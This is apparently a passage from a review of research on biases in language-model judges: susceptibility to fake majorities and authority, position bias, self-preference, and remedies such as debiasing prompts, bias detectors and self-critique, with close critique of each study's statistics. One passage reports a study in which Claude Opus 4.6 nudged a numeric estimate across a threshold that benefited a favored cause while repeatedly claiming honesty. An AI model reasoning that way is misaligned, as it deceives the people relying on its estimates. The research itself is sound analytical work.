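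Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models consistently favor the last answer. They suspect that these models treat the first answer as a step in the reasoning and the second as its conclusion, because their training examples end with the solution. But V3 favored the second answer three times as strongly as R1 did, so the preference can't come from long reasoning traces alone. The researchers also point to similar training data across the DeepSeek models. On the exam questions, V3 favored the first option instead and was more accurate when the correct option came first.

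To test their idea, Wang and colleagues inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The DeepSeek models then chose the later answer more often, an effect the researchers call superficial reflection bias. They show the results only in a chart.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested the same kind of phrase about thinking on 500 pairs, placing the better answer first and the phrase before the second. R1 abandoned 11.4% of its originally correct verdicts, compared with 8.5% for o4-mini, 8.7% for the non-reasoning Kimi K2 and 33.7% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is therefore not specific to reasoning models. Some of these changes are probably random, and we can't tell how much the mention of thinking matters without a neutral sentence in the same place for comparison.

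In the distraction test, judges mostly moved away from whichever answer the irrelevant sentence mentioned. V3 was right on 70% of the original Emerton pairs, 40% when the sentence mentioned the right answer, and 90% when it mentioned the wrong one. R1's accuracy changed less, from 68% to 56% and 82% respectively. The paper's text gives R1's loss as 18%, which is correct only as a share of its original accuracy, since the drop was 12 percentage points. The text then compares the 18% with changes of at most 4 points on the exam questions, which makes the contrast look larger than it is.

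### Three remedies for misleading cues

Wang and colleagues tried three additions to the judge's instructions. The first, a debiasing instruction, names all four cues and tells the judge to form its own view before considering other opinions, check expert claims, give every position equal attention and ignore irrelevant details. The second gives five worked examples for each bias. In one, a Harvard professor says that the symbol Na stands for nitrogen, and the analysis explains why sodium is correct. The third asks the judge to reflect on whether its reasoning is biased and to correct it if so, without naming any bias. The judge does this within the same response, so no second call is needed.

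They tested the remedies on Truthy-DPO and Chemistry, which they describe as the most vulnerable datasets. But the false majority had lowered average accuracy less on Truthy-DPO than on any other preference dataset, and had not lowered it on Chemistry. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding each remedy to the misleading prompt.

| Cue and dataset | Judges | Debiasing instruction | Examples | Reflection |
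|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, Truthy | Ordinary | +22.0 | +28.3 | +7.7 |
| | Reasoning | +15.0 | +23.5 | +12.0 |
| Majority, Chemistry | Ordinary | −4.3 | +8.0 | +7.7 |
| | Reasoning | +1.5 | −3.0 | +7.5 |
| Authority, Truthy | Ordinary | +0.7 | +14.3 | +0.7 |
| | Reasoning | +2.5 | +12.0 | 0.0 |
| Authority, Chemistry | Ordinary | +14.0 | +20.3 | +16.0 |
| | Reasoning | +13.5 | 0.0 | +15.5 |

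These figures only partly support the paper's claim that reflection works especially well for reasoning models. Reasoning models gained more from reflection than ordinary models in one of the four tests and about the same in the others. Examples helped most on Truthy, but their effect in Chemistry varied widely. Llama 3.3's accuracy there rose from 43% to 81% with a false majority and examples, although it never scored above 47% on the unaltered questions. Excluding this outlier, examples lowered average accuracy in the majority test by 5 points.

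The success of examples on Truthy may also be misleading. All five judges were more accurate with both the false majority and the examples than with neither. Llama 3.3 went from 68% without a cue to 40% with one, and then to 80% with the examples. Ignoring the cue would only return a judge to its accuracy without one. In the published majority and authority examples, as in the tests, the crowd and the expert are always wrong. A judge that learned to reject the cued answer would therefore get every two-answer question right. In the Chemistry majority test, which has ten options, rejecting one still leaves nine, which may be why the examples helped less there.

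None of the remedies reduced position bias much. Average accuracy changed by −5 to +4 points. The paper's text reports a 6-point gain from examples when the correct Truthy answer came first, but its table shows a 5-point loss.

The study also doesn't report accuracy with the remedies on unaltered items, which a developer would need to know before adding a warning to every prompt. In 2026, Wang and colleagues reported this kind of result for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, using debiasing prompts from earlier work as a baseline for their training method with balanced cues. On test questions without a cue, the prompts lowered both models' accuracy by only about 2 points. On questions with a false majority cue, they raised the smaller model's accuracy from 68% to 75% but lowered the larger model's from 70% to 65%.

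On a second set of questions, the warning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy without any cue from 66% to 41%, so a warning that helps one model can harm another in the same family. The researchers think such prompts make models reject helpful and harmful signals alike, but these questions contained no signal to reject. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so many responses may have lacked a usable answer.

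### A separate model that looks for bias

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, gave the task of finding bias to a second model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector (RBD). It works with any judge, including commercial models that outsiders can't retrain:

1. The judge gives its verdict.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict, the judge's name and definitions of the biases. It writes an analysis and ends with "Yes" or "No" for bias.
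3. If the label is "No", the verdict stands. If it is "Yes", the judge receives the analysis and decides again.
4. The detector checks the new verdict, and the loop continues until it finds no bias or reaches a limit.

The researchers trained detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four biases: verbosity, position, majority and emotional tone. They labeled a verdict biased if the judge was right on the original item but wrong on the changed one. They then used a larger reasoning model to generate an explanation for each case, and kept about 1,670 explanations that reached the correct label. Including the judge's name lets the detector take the judge's capability into account. In one case, the detector's explanation cited GPT-4o-mini's smaller size as a reason it was more likely to rely on a majority claim.

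With Llama 3.1-70B as judge, the 8B detector did much better than an instruction to avoid the biases. The figures are percentage accuracy, except for position bias, where they are how often the judge was right in both orders.

| Bias | No remedy | Debiasing instruction | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 56.2 | 57.6 | 94.0 |
| Position | 53.4 | 55.8 | 61.4 |
| Majority | 65.6 | 66.4 | 71.0 |
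| Emotional tone | 86.1 | 85.6 | 90.0 |

The written analysis improved accuracy more than the "Yes" label alone. GPT-4o's accuracy on the verbosity test rose from 71.6% to 76.4% with only the label, and to 91.2% with the full analysis.

Debiasing probably doesn't account for all of the verbosity gains. In this test, the right answer to a grade-school math problem is a bare number and the wrong one is a full worked solution, so a detector that can do the arithmetic could identify the correct answer for the judge. The results for Llama 3.1-8B suggest something like this. The detector raised its accuracy on the altered pairs from 20% to 92%, yet only 44% of pairs were judged correctly both before and after the alteration. Even if the judge had originally been right on all of the 8% it got wrong after the alteration, its original accuracy would have been only 52%. Removing a bias should return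 a judge to its original accuracy, but here accuracy ended up at least 40 points higher.

The detector could also have learned that the short answer was always right in its training data. It helped less on questions from another field, raising Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 71% to 80%, compared with 23% to 87% on the math problems. The 14B detector raised accuracy on the questions from the other field to 88%.

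Each check by the detector generates about 470 tokens and takes 6.6 seconds on one high-end graphics processor. Yang and colleagues put the cost at about $2.40 per thousand examples. Any second verdict adds to the delay. The developer also has to run another model.

### Warnings and self-critique on newer judges

Yin and colleagues asked whether newer judges still need a separate detector. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on seven biases, including the four that the detector had learned to detect. One remedy was to warn the judge about the specific bias being tested. In another, self-critique, the judge gave a verdict, critiqued it for signs of the named bias in a second call, and reconsidered it in a third. The table averages results across the three judges. It reports consistency for position bias and accuracy, in percent, for every other bias.

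| Bias | No remedy | Warning | Self-critique | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 88.5 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Position | 83.7 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 72.9 |
| Majority | 91.3 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
| Emotional tone | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| Fake authority | 67.0 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Confident wording | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 94.0 |
| Formatting | 94.7 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 92.5 |

Self-critique improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, while warnings helped mainly against fake authority and did nothing against verbosity or formatting. Yin and colleagues emphasize that the detector often made judgments worse on the three biases it was not trained on. But its worst result was on position bias, which it was trained on: all three judges became less consistent, and Gemma fell from 84% to 60%.

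On the authority test, Claude made 106 errors without a remedy. The warning corrected 62 of them, and self-critique corrected only 28. One question was what link a fraudulent paper on vaccines and autism had confirmed. In its critique, Claude noted the fraud but found no bias, because the wrong answer addressed the question more directly. A critic that looks only for a biased motive can therefore approve a verdict even after identifying a factual error in it.

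Naming the bias also made self-critique more effective against verbosity and fake authority. When Claude looked for "any systematic bias" rather than a named one, it improved just as much on position and emotional tone, but its gain fell from 4.6 points to 0.8 on verbosity and from 5.6 to 2.0 on fake authority. A second look alone therefore doesn't explain the full gains on those two biases, and a developer who doesn't know to expect them will get less from self-critique.

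Bias from majority claims and answer order may no longer be strong enough to justify the extra calls. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the 2026 LLM judges that hardly reacted to answer order also showed no clear bias toward claimed majorities, but fake citations on the better answer still misled them. The authority warning could make this problem worse. The test by Yin and colleagues would not reveal that, because it puts fake citations only on wrong answers.

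## Judges grading their own answers: does reasoning reduce self-preference?

A developer can see a fake citation or a claimed majority in the prompt and delete it or warn the judge about it. Self-preference is harder to spot because the judge's own answer is usually unlabeled. The judge may pick that answer because the style is familiar, because the judge would make the same mistake again, or because the answer is better. Two research groups disagree about whether reasoning reduces this bias, partly because they separate these explanations differently.

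### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions whose answers can be checked. These were the 500 math problems of MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and the Python tasks of MBPP+, which are checked by running the code. Eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families answered the questions. Each then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from Llama 3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. A win in one order and a tie in the other counted as a win, while picking different answers in the two orders counted as a tie.

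Self-preference is legitimate when the judge's own answer is right and the other is wrong, and harmful when the reverse is true. In strong judges, most of it was legitimate. When exactly one of two math answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, that choice was correct about 97% of the time. Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

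A strong model makes few mistakes, so these figures say little about how it judges the mistakes it does make. For that, Chen and colleagues define the harmful self-preference propensity:

HSPP = (pairs where the judge picks its own wrong answer) / (pairs where its own answer is wrong and the other is right).

If a judge sees ten such pairs and picks its own answer on six, declares a tie on two and picks the right answer on two, its HSPP is 60%. On MATH500, HSPP rose with model size in the Qwen family, from 57% for the 3B model to 86% for Qwen2.5-72B, but among the Llama models it was 33% at 3B and 34% for Llama 3.3-70B.

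The 86% probably depends on very few answers. It is an average over the seven opponents, each with equal weight. Qwen2.5-72B scored 100% against five of them, but only 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. A weak model rarely solves a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so some of the 100% figures may come from a few pairs.

### Three amounts of reasoning

In these tests the judge wrote only one letter, for the winner or a tie. For the CoT condition, Chen and colleagues then let five of the judges write freely before the verdict. For long reasoning, they used versions of Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The table gives the HSPP in percent with no reasoning, CoT and long reasoning.

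| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 29.5 → 22.8 → 15.3 | 48.1 → 41.2 → 40.2 | 65.4 → 21.1 → 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 34.3 → 21.2 → 17.6 | 73.4 → 68.5 → 61.9 | 44.1 → 34.8 → 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 → 19.3 → 17.0 | 63.6 → 40.4 → 33.1 | 47.7 → 32.7 → 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5 → 27.0 → 24.0 | 68.4 → 63.3 → 53.1 | 53.6 → 41.5 → 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0 → 56.2 → 34.6 | 76.0 → 57.1 → 55.9 | 50.2 → 30.1 → 5.4 |

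The rate fell with CoT, and again with long reasoning, for every judge on every task. On average, CoT lowered it from 50% to 29% in math, from 66% to 54% on MMLU and from 52% to 32% in coding. Long reasoning lowered it further, to 22%, 49% and 11%. The effect was smaller on MMLU, plausibly because MMLU tests knowledge more than reasoning. CoT used about 100 to 520 tokens per verdict, depending on the judge and task, and long reasoning used about 400 to 1,500.

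The CoT comparison is cleaner because the same model judges the same answers. The long-reasoning judges are different models that wrote their own answers, so they judge different mistakes, which matters most in coding. The R1-trained version of Qwen 32B picked its own faulty program over a correct one from the small model Phi-3.5 only 2.3% of the time. A nonzero rate that low requires at least 43 pairs, whereas the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B's rates against Phi-3.5, 56.3% and 25.0%, could come from as few as 16. The R1-trained model therefore failed on many problems that a much smaller model solved. Some of these failures may have been obvious ones that any judge would reject, such as code that didn't run.

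Even the cleaner comparison doesn't show whether CoT made the judges less partial to their own answers or just better at finding mistakes in any answer.

### Swapping in another model's mistake

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* argues that the second possibility explains most of the self-preference in earlier studies. HSPP covers only questions the judge itself got wrong, and a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognize the right solution. It would then often choose a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it.

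The researchers test this by keeping the question and the right answer, and replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Let s(own) be the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the right one, averaged over both orders, and s(other) the same probability for the replacement. Then

excess = average over questions of [s(own) − s(other)].

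If several other models got the question wrong, s(other) is an average over their answers. Two judges on MATH500 show how much the control can change the result:

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Excess | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |

Qwen2.5-72B accepted other models' wrong answers about a third of the time, so more than half of its apparent self-preference was ordinary poor grading. The remaining 20 percentage points are statistically significant but come from only 20 items. Llama 3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers about a third of the time, but it was slightly more likely to accept those of other models, so its errors show no sign of favoritism.

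(Qwen2.5-72B starts at 54% here and at 86% in the earlier study partly because the measures differ. Chen and colleagues give every opponent equal weight and count a win plus a tie as a win, while the control uses average vote probabilities.)

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applies the control to four earlier lines of work, covering summaries, translations, open-ended requests, math, knowledge and code. In the published version, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

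That average can hide strong favoritism in particular judges, because judges with a negative excess, such as Llama 3.1-8B, offset those with a positive one. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B kept 19.3 of its original 62.0 points and Llama 3.3-70B kept 23.3 of 65.4, about a third in each case. But on MATH500, only two of the eleven judges, the largest Qwen models, had a significant positive excess.

A positive excess can also arise without any preference for the judge's own writing. If the judge repeats an arithmetic mistake while grading, its own wrong answer will look right and another model's different wrong answer will look wrong. To check for this, the researchers repeated the test using only replacements with the same wrong result as the judge's answer. Averaged over the math, knowledge and coding tasks, the excess was still about 8 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13 for Llama 3.3-70B.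 For the other eight judges it was zero or slightly negative. The three large judges therefore seem to favor something about their own wording or reasoning as well as their conclusions.

### Chain of thought under the same control

The researchers also repeated the CoT test with the five judges from the earlier study. In the table, "votes" is the percentage of votes for the judge's own wrong answer, and "excess" is that percentage minus the control, in percentage points. Each cell gives the figure without CoT, then with it.

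| Judge | MATH500 votes | MATH500 excess | MMLU votes | MMLU excess | MBPP+ votes | MBPP+ excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32.9 → 16.2 | −4.7 → −7.3 | 35.5 → 46.0 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 29.6 → 22.1 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21.4 → 29.4 | −3.8 → 4.4 | 65.4 → 68.2 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 38.7 → 26.8 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 → 46.6 | 9.4 → 18.9 | 52.8 → 48.1 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 45.0 → 27.0 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
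| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7 → 45.9 | −2.8 → 18.4 | 60.0 → 69.6 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 25.8 → 37.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1 → 46.6 | 12.4 → 8.3 | 67.6 → 69.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 15.3 → 30.1 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

The paper concludes that CoT helps inconsistently, and that self-preference rose with it in the Qwen judges and on MMLU. On MMLU, only the raw votes rose, and they did so for four of the five judges. The excess, which is the paper's corrected measure, fell for all five, from an average of 12.8 points to 2.7. It fell while the raw votes rose because the judges also became more likely to accept other models' wrong answers, with the implied rate rising from about 44% to 58%. On these figures, CoT made the judges worse at grading MMLU answers but more even-handed.

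In math, the excess rose with CoT for three of the five judges, including two of the three Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B went from accepting about 40% of other models' mistakes to 28%, but still accepted 47% of its own, down from 50%. Reasoning seems to have helped it find errors in other models' work but not in its own. In coding, the excess fell for four judges and was at most 4 points with CoT.

None of these changes is reliable on its own, because the tests with and without CoT cover very different numbers of items. Llama 3.1-8B's MMLU figures come from 145 items without CoT and 887 with it. Qwen2.5-14B's math figures, where the excess rose by 21 points, come from 28 and 122 items. Some of the differences may come from the questions rather than the reasoning.

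The two studies' results also differ before any correction. Chen and colleagues found that CoT cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful self-preference (HSPP) in math from 57% to 19%, while raw votes for a judge's own answer fell by only 3 points in the retest. Position bias may explain part of this difference. A judge that picks the first slot in both orders gives opposite winners, which Chen and colleagues count as a tie, so its HSPP would be 0% even though its average vote for its own answer would be 50%. On LLMBar, CoT made all five judges less consistent when the answers swapped places. If CoT did the same here, HSPP would have fallen even if the judges still favored their own answers just as much. Flip rates with and without CoT would show whether this happened, but neither study reports them.

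The evidence therefore better supports the claim that CoT reduces harmful verdicts than the claim that it reduces favoritism. With CoT and a position swap, the five judges less often chose their own wrong answer as the winner, which may be what matters most to a developer. But in the controlled math test, all three Qwen judges still had a significant excess of 8 to 19 points with CoT.

### Equal answers and separate dimensions

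Another way to control for quality is to compare answers that are about equally good, so that a fair judge has no reason to prefer its own. In one study, 20 models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their scores differed by at most 0.25.

Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. The researchers measured self-preference as the rate at which a model picked its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline was the rate at which the same model picked a preselected answer both times when the answers came from two other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, an open model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a self-preference of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet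 4.5 had the opposite bias, picking its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, or −22.9 points.

Eight of the models significantly favored their own answers, and nine favored other models' answers. Training for long reasoning made no clear difference in the closest available comparison. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B had a self-preference of +12.4 points and the ordinary version had +9.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

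Subtracting a judge's average treatment of other models as a baseline doesn't rule out every other explanation for why it favors its own answers. A judge that rates detailed answers higher and also writes them will favor its own, just as it would favor any other model's detailed answers. The baseline doesn't cancel this preference because it averages over models that write in many styles.

The researchers then tried to reduce the bias in four models that strongly favored themselves. They prompted each judge to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before giving an overall verdict. As in Branch-Solve-Merge, the separate criteria are meant to keep one attractive feature from deciding the verdict. Self-preference fell for all four models, by 31.5% on average. An ordinary CoT prompt did worse, and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

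Much of the average reduction comes from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 70%. The other three models must have improved by less than 20% on average. It is also unclear whether the judges assessed the dimensions separately. The method's description includes a majority vote over the five choices, but the printed prompt tells the judge to output only a single letter, so an ordinary model can't write down its five choices for a program to count. The experiment may therefore have tested a reminder to consider five dimensions. Such a reminder takes much less compute than scoring each dimension in its own call, but it also makes it easier for the judge to ignore them.

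### Comparisons with outside judges

Results from late 2026 suggest that explicit criteria do not reliably reduce self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer more favorably than a panel of outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, and showing the judges which model had written each answer weakened it slightly.

The researchers conclude, partly from earlier work with fully objective rubrics, that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. Their own test, which removed one rubric, shows only that this rubric wasn't causing the bias, not whether a better one would reduce it. Comparing a judge with outside judges also doesn't separate self-preference from repeated mistakes. A model that gets a fact about a drug wrong in its answer will also approve the error when judging, while a more accurate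 panel will mark the answer down.

Zarei and colleagues made a similar comparison on news summaries and found no self-preference. GPT-OSS-120b scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the combined estimate from three other judges, and below that estimate in three of four conditions. It also called pairs equal at least as often when one of the summaries was its own. The task may explain the difference from the medical results. A judge of summaries has the article in its prompt and can check each claim against it, so errors in its knowledge matter less. This result covers only one judge and may not hold for others.

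Some remedies for the remaining bias don't depend on the judge's reasoning. *Breaking the Mirror* steers the model away from self-preference by changing its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing the prompt. This prevented the bias in up to 97% of cases, but it also made verdicts unstable when the judge had been right to prefer its own answer. The method requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. Developers without that access can use a different model as the judge, or a panel of judges from several model families.

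## Longer reasoning and position bias: the truncation experiment

Long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference more than a CoT prompt did, and thinking mode made Qwen 3's verdicts more consistent when the order of the answers was swapped. But in *More Thinking, More Bias*, Xiao Wang (2026) found that longer reasoning traces were associated with more position bias for almost every model tested.

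Xiao Wang tested thirteen configurations of reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, not judging tasks. A position bias score measured how strongly a model's choice depended on an option's place in the list instead of its content. After controlling for accuracy, trace length correlated positively with this score in twelve of the thirteen configurations, with coefficients between 0.11 and 0.41.

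DeepSeek-R1 had little position bias overall, although it had favored the later of two answers when Wang and colleagues tested it as a judge. R1 may have had little bias here because it knew most of the answers.

### What controlling for accuracy leaves out

Hard questions produce long traces. They also produce more guessing, and a guessing model is more likely to fall back on a favorite slot. Length and bias would then rise together even if length had no effect on bias, which is why the analysis has to control for accuracy. The standard tool for this is the partial correlation. With L for length, B for bias and A for accuracy, it is

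r(L,B | A) = [r(L,B) − r(L,A) · r(B,A)] / √[(1 − r(L,A)²)(1 − r(B,A)²)].

This removes the influence of difficulty only if accuracy measures difficulty well, but accuracy is a rough measure. A model can get a hard question right by luck or after long reasoning.

The published correlations are compatible with length having a real effect on bias and also with it having none. Suppose length has no effect, and length, bias and accuracy are correlated only because all three depend on difficulty. If difficulty has a correlation of 0.7 with length, 0.7 with bias and −0.7 with accuracy, then length and bias have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and each has a correlation of −0.49 with accuracy. Controlling for accuracy leaves a correlation between length and bias of (0.49 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.33, which is well inside Xiao Wang's range.

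They are also modest. Even a correlation of 0.41 leaves about 83% of the variation in bias unexplained.

### Cutting a trace and resuming it

The truncation experiment is meant to test more directly whether longer reasoning causes position bias. Xiao Wang cut finished reasoning traces at different points, let the model continue from each cut, and counted how often the new answer switched to the option in the position the model tends to choose. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 16% to 32% as the cuts came later.

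The truncation experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researcher, not the model, sets how much of the trace the model starts from. If early and late cuts differ only in how much reasoning they keep, the earlier reasoning must be making the model more likely to pick the favored slot. But the cuts can differ in other ways.

If the cuts come after a fixed number of tokens, only long traces can be cut late, and long traces come mostly from hard questions. The late group would then contain more questions on which the model has low confidence and changes its answer more easily. Cutting at fixed percentages of a trace's length avoids this, because every trace can be cut at every percentage. So would comparing early and late cuts of the same trace.

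The percentages also need to be compared with chance. On a question with four options, a model that switches to another answer at random will land on the favored slot a third of the time, provided it didn't start there. Moves to the favored slot are therefore stronger evidence of position bias when they outnumber moves to each of the other slots. If the reasoning is cut off late, the remaining text may also include a sentence such as "so it must be B", and the model may only be repeating that conclusion.

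*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar procedure, cutting traces by percentage. It gave the partial traces back to three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models and measured the probability of each option. The models became more accurate and more committed to one option as they received more of the trace, mainly because of its relevant content. Both results can hold if later reasoning leads to the right option on most questions and to the favored slot on some of those where the model remains unsure.

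### When the first estimate is unwelcome

A trace may also be long because the reasoning is heading toward an answer the model is biased against. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. They then reversed the rule and compared the answers. Most models' estimates were skewed toward the side that benefited the good cause.

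In one run, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate had to stay below 40 million for the good cause. In the summary of its reasoning, the estimate falls from 54 million spots to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. The model repeatedly claims along the way that it is giving an honest estimate.

Models in this task reason longer when their first estimate falls on the unwelcome side of the threshold, which makes the relation between length and bias hard to interpret. Suppose a model makes 100 estimates, and half of the first attempts favor the good cause. The model accepts those 50 quickly. It keeps working on the other 50, finds reasons to move 20 of them over the threshold, and gives up on the remaining 30.

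| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 50 | 50 |
| Final answer favors the good cause | 50 (100%) | 20 (40%) |
| Estimate moved to the good side | 0 | 20 (40%) |

Long reasoning appears to reduce bias if we look only at final answers, because the short traces all favor the good cause, but the same data suggest that it increases bias if we count revisions. Neither correlation shows what would happen if the model had to reason longer about an estimate it was ready to accept.

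Position bias could work similarly. The most biased traces will be short if the model first picks the option in the position it favors and stops there, and long if it first picks a different option but keeps returning to the one in the favored position.

Studies of social bias also disagree about how well reasoning length predicts biased or incorrect answers. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that longer traces from Qwen3 models had much higher odds of ending in a biased output. Traces labeled as overthinking averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the others, and the label still predicted bias after the researchers accounted for length. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), incorrect answers also followed longer reasoning on average, but the correlations between length and correctness were only −0.15 to −0.23. Length therefore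 explained at most about 5% of the variation in correctness.

### Adding reasoning to the same questions

Another approach is to give the same questions to the same model with more and with less reasoning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, did this with about 14,000 questions from MMLU. They put the correct option in slot A for every question, then in B, C and D, and measured bias as the gap between the best and worst slot:

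Δ = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy.

A model that is right 80% of the time when the correct option is in position A and 72% when it is in position D, with accuracy for the other positions in between, has a Δ of 8 points. The table gives Δ for models with thinking mode off. "Examples" means that the prompt included five solved questions, with written reasoning in the CoT version.

| Model | Direct answer | CoT | Direct answer, examples | CoT, examples |
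|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

CoT lowered Δ in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Without examples, average Δ fell from 8.0 to 3.5 points. For GPT-5.2, Δ did not change in one comparison and rose in the other. Thinking mode further reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's bias, while DeepSeek-V4 had little bias left to reduce.

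This looks like a contradiction of Xiao Wang's result, but the two studies ask different questions. Li and colleagues compare prompts on the same questions. Xiao Wang's correlation compares long and short traces, all of them from models that reason. Suppose the favored slot decides the following shares of answers:

| Questions | Typical trace | Decided by slot, no reasoning | Decided by slot, with reasoning |
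|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 tokens | 4% | 1% |
| Hard | 3,000 tokens | 40% | 20% |

Here reasoning reduces bias on both kinds of question, but answers with long reasoning traces are twenty times as biased as those with short ones. A developer deciding whether to turn reasoning on needs the comparison between answers with and without it.

Li and colleagues don't distinguish a reduction in bias from a reduction in errors. Their English results also may not carry over to other languages. With CoT, GPT-5.2's Δ was 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3-32B's was 29.5 in Arabic. They didn't test direct answers in those languages, so it's unclear whether CoT helped or hurt there.

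Li and colleagues also gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to five different positions. Both DeepSeek models' performance varied less with position when thinking mode was on. To find out why, the researchers looked at 65 questions on which thinking had helped V3.2. In about two thirds of them, the thinking model had done better at comparing conflicting documents or at picking out the relevant one. As in the Qwen 3 comparison, position seems to have mattered less largely because the models did the task better.

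Reasoning can't reduce bias in that way when no option is correct. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks, where the choice depends on taste. In four small models, CoT raised position bias or reversed its direction. It also made the choices more deterministic, which may explain part of the increase. If a model that picks the first slot 60% of the time starts always making its more likely choice, it will pick the first slot every time.

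In their main experiments, which allowed no written reasoning, changes in presentation mattered most when a model was nearly indifferent between the options. A judge comparing two answers of similar quality is in much the same situation.

### Larger reasoning budgets

Many providers let developers set a budget, which caps the number of thinking tokens. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used budgets of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens to test whether more thinking weakens six biases known from human psychology, which do not include position bias. Two of the six are anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself, and framing, in which describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss changes the choice.

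The test used 30 short management scenarios, each in a neutral version and one with the biasing feature. Seven models from four families chose from numbered options on a scale. The bias score for a scenario is

s = k · (mean choice with the feature − mean choice without it) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of options and k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. On an 11-point scale with k = +1, a shift from an average of 5 to an average of 7 gives s = 0.2.

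Reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. The average size of the shift, ignoring direction, was 0.03 higher with reasoning (95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074), which could be due to chance. Any reduction in bias from reasoning was probably very small compared with the typical shift of 0.2 to 0.3. No model's bias reliably fell as it used more thinking tokens.

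The second result covers a much narrower range than the budgets suggest, because Kraishan also recorded how many tokens the models used:

| Model | Budget 1,024 | Budget 4,096 | Budget 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Raising the reasoning budget eightfold increased Claude's average token use by about 40% and barely changed GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the smallest budget. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of several thousand extra tokens, and a developer who raises a judge's budget should check whether the judge uses more tokens as a result.

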